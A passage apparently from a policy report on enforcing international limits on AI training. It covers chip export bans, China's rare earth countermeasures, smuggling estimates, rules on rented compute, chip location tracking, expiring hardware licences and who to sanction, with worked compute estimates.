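China has gained even more leverage from rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and many other machines. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. In October it announced much broader controls, including a licence requirement for some foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. At the end of the month, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea, and China suspended the October controls and the minerals ban for a year.

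In some respects, China's measures resembled graduated sanctions more than the American ones did. They followed identifiable American actions, and China eased them for fixed periods in return for specific concessions. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October rare earth controls by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. On 24 November it also extended the suspension of the minerals ban by two months, to 27 January 2027. The ban will then return unless China acts, much as American sanctions on Iran return when a president does not renew a waiver.

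During the suspension, exporters still need licences for the minerals, and China still forbids sales to American military users or for military purposes, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). China can therefore slow deliveries without formally ending the truce.

China's restraint in November is harder to interpret. Its Commerce Ministry said the new chip rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended the minerals suspension. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Chinese officials saw Trump as their best hope of stopping further controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Reimposing the rare earth controls would have ended the truce and strengthened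 Trump's more hawkish advisers. China may also have preferred to keep its strongest threat for later, because using it would push American companies to look harder for other suppliers.

China's other countermeasure is to buy fewer foreign chips. After the United States allowed H20 sales in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from ordering the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of access. In early 2026, according to reports that Tang and Tran cite, regulators approved some foreign chip imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. They also told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

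This leaves China with somewhat less computing power now, because its own chips are generally less capable and in short supply. But its companies gain experience with domestic chips and have less to fear from the next American ban. It also lets China refuse relief, because the United States cannot reward good conduct with H200s if the Chinese government does not want its companies to depend on them.

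If the United States cut off chip exports to China for breaking an AI agreement, it would have to expect China to restrict mineral exports in return. American officials have urged other countries to help build supplies outside China, but new mines and refineries usually take years to open. Until then, each president would have to decide whether punishing the breach was worth the damage to American car makers and weapons manufacturers.

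## How quickly a chip cutoff takes effect

American car makers could feel the loss of Chinese minerals within weeks. A country that lost access to American chips would feel much less at first, because an export ban only stops new chips from arriving. The chips the country already has, its installed stock, keep working for years.

### What 50,000 chips can do

Suppose a state leaves an agreement on AI training, and every supplier stops selling to it the same day. It holds 50,000 H100-equivalents. In a well-run training job each delivers about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of its top speed, so together they deliver:

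50,000 × 4×10¹⁴ = 2×10¹⁹ operations a second

Belfield put the largest training runs by September 2024 at 10²⁶ FLOP. The state could do a run of that size in 58 days, and about 6×10²⁶ FLOP of training in a year. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP, one of the largest public estimates for any model. The state could match that amount of compute in 289 days without buying another chip. The leading developers have probably done larger runs in 2026, but they publish too little for outsiders to be sure.

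These figures overstate what the state could do with its chips. They are based on every chip working on one job, but in practice the chips would be spread among companies that use them to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, points out that a lot of the world's AI compute lies outside the top AI companies. The state would have to bring its chips together and join them with fast links. If it could connect only half of them, and ran those at 20% of top speed, the 58-day run would take about 230 days.

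The type of chip matters too. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents only by top speed on 8-bit numbers, so a stock of many weaker chips would probably take longer than the equivalent number of real H100s.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the worldwide power demand of AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate the state needs at least 33 megawatts, and perhaps twice as much if its chips are actual H100s, which are less efficient than newer models. Most countries could spare that. Experienced engineers may be harder to find. They would also need computing time for experiments before the main run, which the 58-day figure doesn't include.

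### The same chips three years later

Chips break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Engineers can restart a job from a saved copy, but a state under sanctions may be unable to replace the failed parts. If it lost 10% of its chips each year, it would have about 36,000 left after three years, and the 58-day run would take 79 days. The 10% rate is a guess, and the state could lower its losses by stripping broken servers for parts.

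Its rivals would meanwhile be buying more chips. Stanford HAI (2026), a university AI institute, puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6 times in the past year, somewhat slower than the average of 3.3 times a year since 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5 times a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

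Better training methods help the state because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a result that took 58 days at the cutoff takes 19 days a year later, before allowing for broken chips. The rate is uncertain. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B did about as well as Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers), thanks to careful selection of its training data. But it may not match Grok 4 on other tests, and training compute depends on more than a model's size. A sanctioned state would also learn more slowly from foreign companies that keep their best methods secret. If its requirement only halved each year, the 58 days would become 29 after a year.

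The table combines these trends. It assumes that the state loses 10% of its chips a year and that its compute needs fall threefold. The largest run elsewhere starts at 5×10²⁶ FLOP and grows 2.5 times a year.

| Years after the cutoff | Chips still working | Share of world stock | Time to reach the ability that 10²⁶ FLOP bought at the cutoff | Time to do as much training as the largest run elsewhere |
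|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.29% | 58 days | 289 days |
| 1 | 45,000 | 0.10% | 21 days | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 40,500 | 0.035% | 8 days | 6 years |
| 3 | 36,450 | 0.012% | 3 days | 17 years |

Three years after a chip cutoff, the state cannot keep up with the leaders, but it can train a model as good as the best of 2024 in about three days.

### Falling behind or being stopped

Whether the ban has worked depends on its purpose. A government that wants a military or commercial lead over a rival can be satisfied if the rival falls further behind. But when an agreement limits AI training because some models are too dangerous to build, the ban fails if a state builds one, even two years after others could have.

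A chip cutoff also leaves a state behind only if other states keep advancing. Under an agreement, the states that complied would have stopped their own largest runs, so the defector would overtake them within 58 days. To get ahead again, they would have to restart large training runs and give up the limit they were trying to enforce. They might also need new data centres. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, and that the quickest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Partly on this basis, Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, but the state in the example could complete two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

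Stopping the state altogether would mean taking away nearly all its chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The state's 50,000 chips would pass that limit in 14 hours. At the same efficiency, even 80 H100-equivalents could reach it in a year. Scher and colleagues therefore want every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents moved into monitored facilities. Sixteen would need about five years to reach the limit. Their plan includes export controls but also relies on finding and monitoring existing chips.

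The threshold is deliberately cautious, and a higher one would be easier to defend. Other governments would have to leave the state with fewer than about 7,900 working H100-equivalents to prevent a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. An export ban still could not achieve this if the state already had 50,000, so those governments would have to disable or remove chips already delivered.

The threat of a ban may still deter a government that cares about its long-term position. But most of the harm comes late even if every supplier joins on the first day, so the threat has the same weakness as the gradual sanctions in the earlier deterrence model.

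### Where the world's chips are

The 50,000 chips in the example would be a modest holding for a large technology company, and the countries that matter most to any AI agreement have far more. The United States received 72% of all the AI compute supplied since 2022, and China received about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which are useful because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share was between 60% and 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. It had risen to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China received about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them were slower models.

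Other methods give different results. An earlier Epoch AI count of known chip clusters put the United States at about three-quarters of the total in May 2025 and China at 15%, a ratio of five to one. The customs estimate implies seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives roughly 16 to one, which *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes as a lead in training compute. These figures don't show who uses the chips. Companies can rent computing power in other countries, so China's companies probably have access to more than the chips in China provide.

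Even a small share of the world's compute is a large number of chips. Epoch's smuggling estimates imply that China held about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million. A training run on 200,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks and Grok 4's total in 72 days. If China then received no new chips and lost 10% of its stock each year, it could still match the largest run elsewhere within a year for about the next 19 months.

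The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if the United States completely banned chip sales to China in 2026 and no chips were smuggled, it would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. If the government instead allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. A ban would therefore make a big difference to how much computing power China adds, but it would not remove the two million equivalents China already has.

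How quickly a cutoff takes effect also depends on how many chips the sanctioning country sells beforehand. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved exports of 879,868 AI chips to China, though Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, notes that approved chips were not necessarily delivered. If all of them had arrived, and each was about as fast as an H100, China's stock would have grown by more than 40%. A government that sells chips to gain leverage also gives the buyer a reserve that would last longer under a later ban.

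### Smuggled chips

Some chips would still arrive after a ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute and 3% of the world's. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggling would have supplied more of China's AI compute than legal imports and domestic factories combined.

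Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in criminal cases and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated sales in China by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the amount each sold. The two estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, with overlapping ranges. Most of the uncertainty in the first comes from the share of smuggling that is detected, for which Epoch considered values from 10% to 80%.

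Two other groups had already estimated how many chips were smuggled. CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and used such evidence to estimate the number smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
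| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade records offer a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling on the scale Epoch describes.

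For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in those two years and equates them to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. That is too few to keep China level with the United States, but a large number for anyone enforcing an absolute limit. At Epoch's central estimate for 2025, smugglers brought in 50,000 H100-equivalents about every five weeks.

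A smaller country could not count on the same supply, since it would have fewer dealers and less money. Recent prosecutions may also have reduced the flow to China. A complete ban would tend to increase supply, because buyers would be willing to pay more.

### Chips made in China

China can also make its own AI chips, though far fewer than it wants. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, so its 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce, and at most 6% across Epoch's range of estimates.

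The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached similar percentages from what it called very aggressive assumptions about Huawei. One was that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch's central estimate for the year is now the same number. The forecast of Huawei's share held up because Nvidia grew so quickly, but the number of chips matters more for an absolute limit, and that was double what people had expected.

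Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory shows how long a cutoff can take to work. By the time American controls on this memory began in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million units, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the controls would take up to two years to have their full effect.

The shortage has already changed what Huawei makes. Epoch thinks only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on stored or smuggled memory. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's yearly output could be about one million H100-equivalents by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for China's memory makers, output could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030. A ban in 2030 might therefore have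 much less effect on China than one in 2027.

A country that makes its own chips may still struggle to train models on them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's. Huawei's software has many faults and poor documentation, though Epoch AI expects Chinese companies to accept the drawbacks of domestic chips when they cannot get better ones.

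According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training of its later V4 model. The article also describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder said the company had been allotted about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Huawei is building on a larger scale at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch puts that data centre at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

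### Models anyone can download

A sanctioned state may not need to train its own model, because some developers publish trained models that anyone can download, run and adapt. Most of China's AI companies release their best models this way. A chip ban cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, and neither can the developer.

Openly released models are not far behind the leaders. Finke uses a 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson of Epoch that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by around seven months, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months. Both figures compare countries rather than open and closed models, but Chinese developers' practice of releasing models openly makes them a reasonable guide. The gap may be larger for some skills. Heffernan mentions an American and British assessment that found Kimi K3, an openly released Chinese model, performed significantly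 below the newest American models in cyber operations.

The gap is small given how much less computing power China has. According to an Institute for Progress analysis cited by Heffernan, a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months. In that analysis, Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger ones. If so, a state that lost its chip supply could still gain from foreign progress as long as it could query foreign models.

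Open release makes an absolute limit even harder to enforce. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10²⁴. Both exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and both are free to download. A state with only a few dozen chips could run these models and, with some effort, adapt them to new purposes, but it could not train the next generation from scratch. If an agreement stopped large training runs elsewhere, better free models would also appear more slowly.

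### Why reactors are easier to starve

Unlike a chip, a power reactor needs a continuing supply of fuel and specialised spare parts. Operators of the most common type replace about a third of the fuel roughly every 18 months. A country that imports both fuel and parts will have to reduce the plant's output or shut it down within a few years of losing its suppliers. Because the country can foresee this, it has a reason to negotiate before then.

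India's experience shows that fuel restrictions can reduce a country's reactor output, and that the country can escape them by getting fuel elsewhere. The United States stopped supplying fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur after Congress tightened its export law in 1978, but France took over in the early 1980s and the plant kept running. India built other reactors to use its own uranium, but around 2008 it was mining too little, so they ran at little more than half capacity. The shortage ended after the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules and let it buy uranium abroad.

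A supply cutoff is less effective against a weapons programme than against a power station. North Korea could fuel its plutonium reactor from its own mines, and Iran still had its enriched uranium when sanctions returned. AI chips are more like the weapons programme, because they run on electricity, which nearly every state can generate, and a ban on spare parts would reduce the stock only gradually.

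The high-bandwidth memory, replacement parts and visits from foreign service engineers that a chip factory needs are the nearest thing in AI to imported fuel. If suppliers cut these off, they can limit how many new chips China makes once its stockpiles run out, but the chips already in its data centres will keep running.

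## Cutting off rented compute and chips already delivered

A state that can no longer import chips may still be able to rent them abroad. The Shanghai company INF Tech, for example, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips, none of which had to enter China, by renting servers in Indonesia under a contract worth up to $100 million. According to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish account of The Wall Street Journal's findings, the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

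A government can cut off rented chips by ordering their owner to close the customer's account. To cut off chips that a state holds itself, it would need some control inside the chips.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while the load from a service that answers users' questions rises and falls with demand. The provider can therefore often recognise a training run without reading the customer's data, but it usually can't tell what the model is for.

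In September 2025 Microsoft ended some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after journalists reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records and had not read the customer's content. Those records were enough to confirm a suspicion that journalists, not Microsoft, had raised.

Providers also need to know who is behind the company that signs the contract, because a banned customer can rent through a shell company or a reseller. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would also have required the companies to verify foreign customers' identities. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the department finished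 the rule.

### What American law allows

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies did not treat renting out computing power as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised them that a provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023, BIS barred companies from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not state whether the rule covered renting.

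The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 explicitly covers renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will give companies from China, or from other countries under American arms embargoes, more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The Vanguard USA repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. INF Tech's chips would have come to about seven times the limit.

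In a well-run job, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but in about five months they could do as much training as DeepSeek-R1 received. The limit keeps Chinese customers from renting enough compute to train the largest models, but still lets them train useful ones. BIS adds together data centres that share work, so a customer could not easily avoid the limit by splitting a large job between connected sites.

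The rule also applies to some chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions". Operators must find out who owns their customers. According to National Law Review, if they cannot provide enough information, the chip supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. BIS can therefore put pressure on foreign operators that want more chips, but less on those that already have enough.

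BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The bill, which would let BIS license remote access and penalise violations, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the bill had still not passed the Senate as of 17 November. It will lapse if it has not become law by the time the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

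Congress may settle some of the doubt through legislation. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills due to go into the annual defence act.

BIS also claims that some large rentals have been illegal since 2023, including those in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a ban that nobody could see at the time, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". Nvidia has still told customers it will not sell to companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

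American sanctions law gives the government a firmer basis for cutting off a particular state. Once the president has declared a national emergency, he can forbid American companies to provide services to a foreign government or company. He could also threaten foreign providers with secondary sanctions.

### A cutoff in steps

Governments could use these powers to restrict rented compute gradually. No government has adopted the sequence below as a penalty for breaking an AI agreement, but providers could carry out each step with controls they already have.

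| Step | What the provider does | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Identifies the customer and reports large rentals | Everything it did before |
| Cap on job size | Limits how much training the customer can do | Run existing models and train small ones |
| No new contracts | Refuses renewals and extra chips | Use its current chips until the contract ends |
| Termination | Closes the account | Use chips and saved models it has elsewhere |

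Suppose the state in the earlier example rents its 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of owning them, and its provider caps each job at 10²⁵ FLOP. The state could reach the cap in about six days, save its partly trained model and continue training it as a new job. Ten such jobs would add up to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider would therefore have to add up the compute a customer uses across jobs, and compare records with other providers in case the customer moved between them. Capping the number of connected chips, as BIS does, is easier to check, but even a small cluster can do a lot of training if it runs for long enough.

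Refusing new contracts could take years to have much effect, because large customers often sign for several years at a time. Terminating existing contracts is much faster. If the provider closed the account on day 20 of a 58-day training run, the state would be about a third of the way through, with no chips to continue on. It might still have a saved copy of the partly trained model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that copy takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about three hours. A few days' warning would therefore give the customer time to move the model to a competing provider.

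The provider can also restore access within hours if it has kept the customer's data and left the chips idle. But idle chips earn nothing, so after a few weeks the provider would probably rent them to someone else. A government that wanted to keep offering restored access might have to pay for the unused capacity.

Customers who rent compute risk losing access because of a dispute in which they have little say. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner's staff lost access to their email and company data, although neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A government that saw this would have good reason to buy its own chips, even at a higher cost.

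### Checking where a chip is

Location verification can reveal that someone has moved an owned chip to a country where it should not be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with a coded proof of its identity. The server times the reply:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

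Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds of a server's request is at most 500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply from a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A busy network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be, provided nobody has copied its secret identity key. Because a slow reply could come from either a moved chip or a busy network, it is only a reason to investigate.

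Recent Nvidia chips need no new hardware for this method. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s, and Intel lists the H100 and the newer B200 among chips that can prove their identity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the past year, which would make about 60% of it less than a year old. Older chips are therefore a smaller obstacle than getting every manufacturer and owner to take part.

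Nvidia announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring the health of chips. It said the software was not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

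The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, that would be only about 1% of the world's stock. Nvidia offers the software for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but the coded identity check works only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has neither explained what will happen to customers that refuse nor set a deadline for installing the software. A more basic limitation, noted in TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), is that knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. For example, a tracker would have placed INF Tech's chips in Indonesia, where their owner said they were.

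### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which is also awaiting passage with the defence act, would require some kind of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026.

The bill is weaker than its supporters' descriptions suggest. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, and let the Commerce Secretary waive some rules that might harm American competitiveness. The text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would accept "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be unannounced because owners who know the date can move chips beforehand.

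The same text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the world's stock keeps growing at its recent rate, it will more than double in that time. The requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it might not cover chips that stayed where they were. Governments could use the Act to find smuggled chips, but not to switch off chips that a state had bought legally.

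### Licences that expire

Manufacturers could instead design chips to run only with a current licence. They would build in a lock that accepts only codes signed with a secret key, and each code would let the chip run for a fixed time or number of operations. Before a code expired, the owner would request another. The owner could load it by hand, so the chip would not need a permanent internet connection. To impose a sanction, the licensing body would stop issuing codes.

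This could work much like a supplier's right to recover nuclear exports, except that nobody would have to collect the goods. Its speed would depend on the length of the licence. The table assumes that the state renews the licences for all 50,000 H100-equivalents just before it leaves an agreement.

| Licence period | Training possible before the chips stop | Share of a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
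| 1 day | 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP | 2% |
| 7 days | 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP | 12% |
| 30 days | 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP | 52% |
| 90 days | 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP | All of it, with a month to spare |

If the renewal dates were spread evenly, the state could do about half as much. Shorter licences stop a violator sooner, but they also put honest users at greater risk from a fault in the licensing system. The licensing body could issue monthly licences in normal times, switch to weekly ones when a state gave notice of withdrawal, and then renew fewer chips each week if the state broke its commitments. The licensing body would end the sanction by issuing new codes.

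No major AI chip is known to have such a lock, so almost all installed chips lack one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for pausing large training runs, but describes mechanisms involving hardware changes as among the least ready to deploy. A software update might add a weaker version to some existing chips, though the owner would have to install it.

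If every new chip had a lock from a certain date, and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold each year, the share of chips without a lock would fall to 40% after one year and 6% after three. But the old chips would still run. China's two million H100-equivalents, for instance, would need no licence unless China agreed to replace or register them.

### Guarantees built into hardware

A simple licence either lets a chip run or stops it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would allow finer control. Each chip would have a second processor that monitors it and can enforce rules on its use, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. Such a chip could, for example, keep running an existing model for hospitals while being blocked from joining a training run above an agreed limit.

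FlexHEGs are still a proposal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect early versions to be improvised from existing security modules. They warn that these are unlikely to be secure enough for rival states, because commercial designers plan for weaker attackers and work to tight deadlines. Governments would probably need at least new enclosures, and would have to track all the chips made without them.

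States would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample of finished devices apart. If inspectors examine a share *p* of them, the chance that they examine at least one of *n* compromised devices is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors sample one device in 1,000 and recognise the flaw when they see it, they have a 63% chance of catching a state that sneaks in 1,000 compromised devices, and a chance of over 99% if it sneaks in 5,000. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret training run, which takes thousands of chips, but a poor one against theft of a finished model, for which a single compromised device may be enough.

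### Hidden functions and who holds the keys

China's government was suspicious of American chips before any law required controls on them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged hidden functions in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 could do either, and Nvidia denied that it could. Chinese regulators later asked whether Nvidia's location software could serve as a monitoring tool, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025).

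Nvidia can answer part of this concern because Fleet Intelligence, the program customers install, only collects data and is open source, so buyers can read its code. But reading the code cannot reassure them about the chip itself. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they think a flaw in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot. They suggest that rival states design the parts together and justify each choice to one another.

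Each bloc could also supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules. But a processor's designer could still shut down the other side's chips by building in a hidden flaw that made the processor disagree on command.

Nvidia's main objection is that any shutdown function gives hackers something to attack. A hospital or power company could lose its AI services if criminals stole the signing key or found a fault in the lock. Using separate keys for different groups of chips would limit the damage, and so would slowing the chips gradually instead of stopping them suddenly. Neither would remove the risk, and slowing them gradually would also give a violator more time.

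Buyers may also turn to other suppliers. An American rule that covered only Nvidia would push them towards its competitors. JPMorgan puts Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025. The United States could instead apply the rule to every chip made with American technology, which would leave buyers with mainly Chinese alternatives. Those are still scarce, but fear of a remote shutdown would give other countries a reason to buy them as production grew.

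Resistance would depend largely on who could refuse a licence. If the United States alone held the signing keys, other governments might expect it to threaten a shutdown in a tariff dispute, since it has traded chip access for minerals. An international body could hold the keys instead. Cryptographers can split a signing key so that, say, three of five holders must act together to use it.

The voting rule would matter as much here as it did in Iran's snapback clause. If all five holders had to approve every renewal, any one holder could shut down another country's chips by refusing. If the chips instead kept running until all five agreed to stop them, any one holder could protect a violator by withholding its vote.

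## Penalties aimed at a single developer

If a licensing body stopped issuing codes to a country, every company there would lose the use of its chips, including those that had kept to the agreement. Governments could instead penalise only the developer that broke the agreement. They would then have to establish which company did the training and whether its government was behind it.

### Who is responsible

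The right target depends on whom the developer was working for and where it is based.

| Developer | What investigators need to show | Whom governments would penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company acting for its state | The government directed the training | The state, and the company as its agent |
| Foreign company acting alone | The company did the training without government direction | The company, and perhaps the state if it refuses to intervene |
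| Company at home | The company broke a law or a binding commitment | The company, under domestic law |

In 2009 the United States sanctioned Abdul Qadeer Khan and a group of his associates for their part in a nuclear smuggling network, but did not sanction the Pakistani state. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed in 2004 to selling enrichment technology abroad. Pakistan's government said he had acted without its approval, and pardoned him. Many analysts suspected that the army knew about the sales, but the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

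Under international law, it is hard to hold a state responsible for what a private group does. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required proof that the state had effective control of the operation, and ruled that paying for and equipping the rebels was not enough. A government could therefore subsidise a developer without being legally responsible for its forbidden training run. National sanctions laws can set a lower standard.

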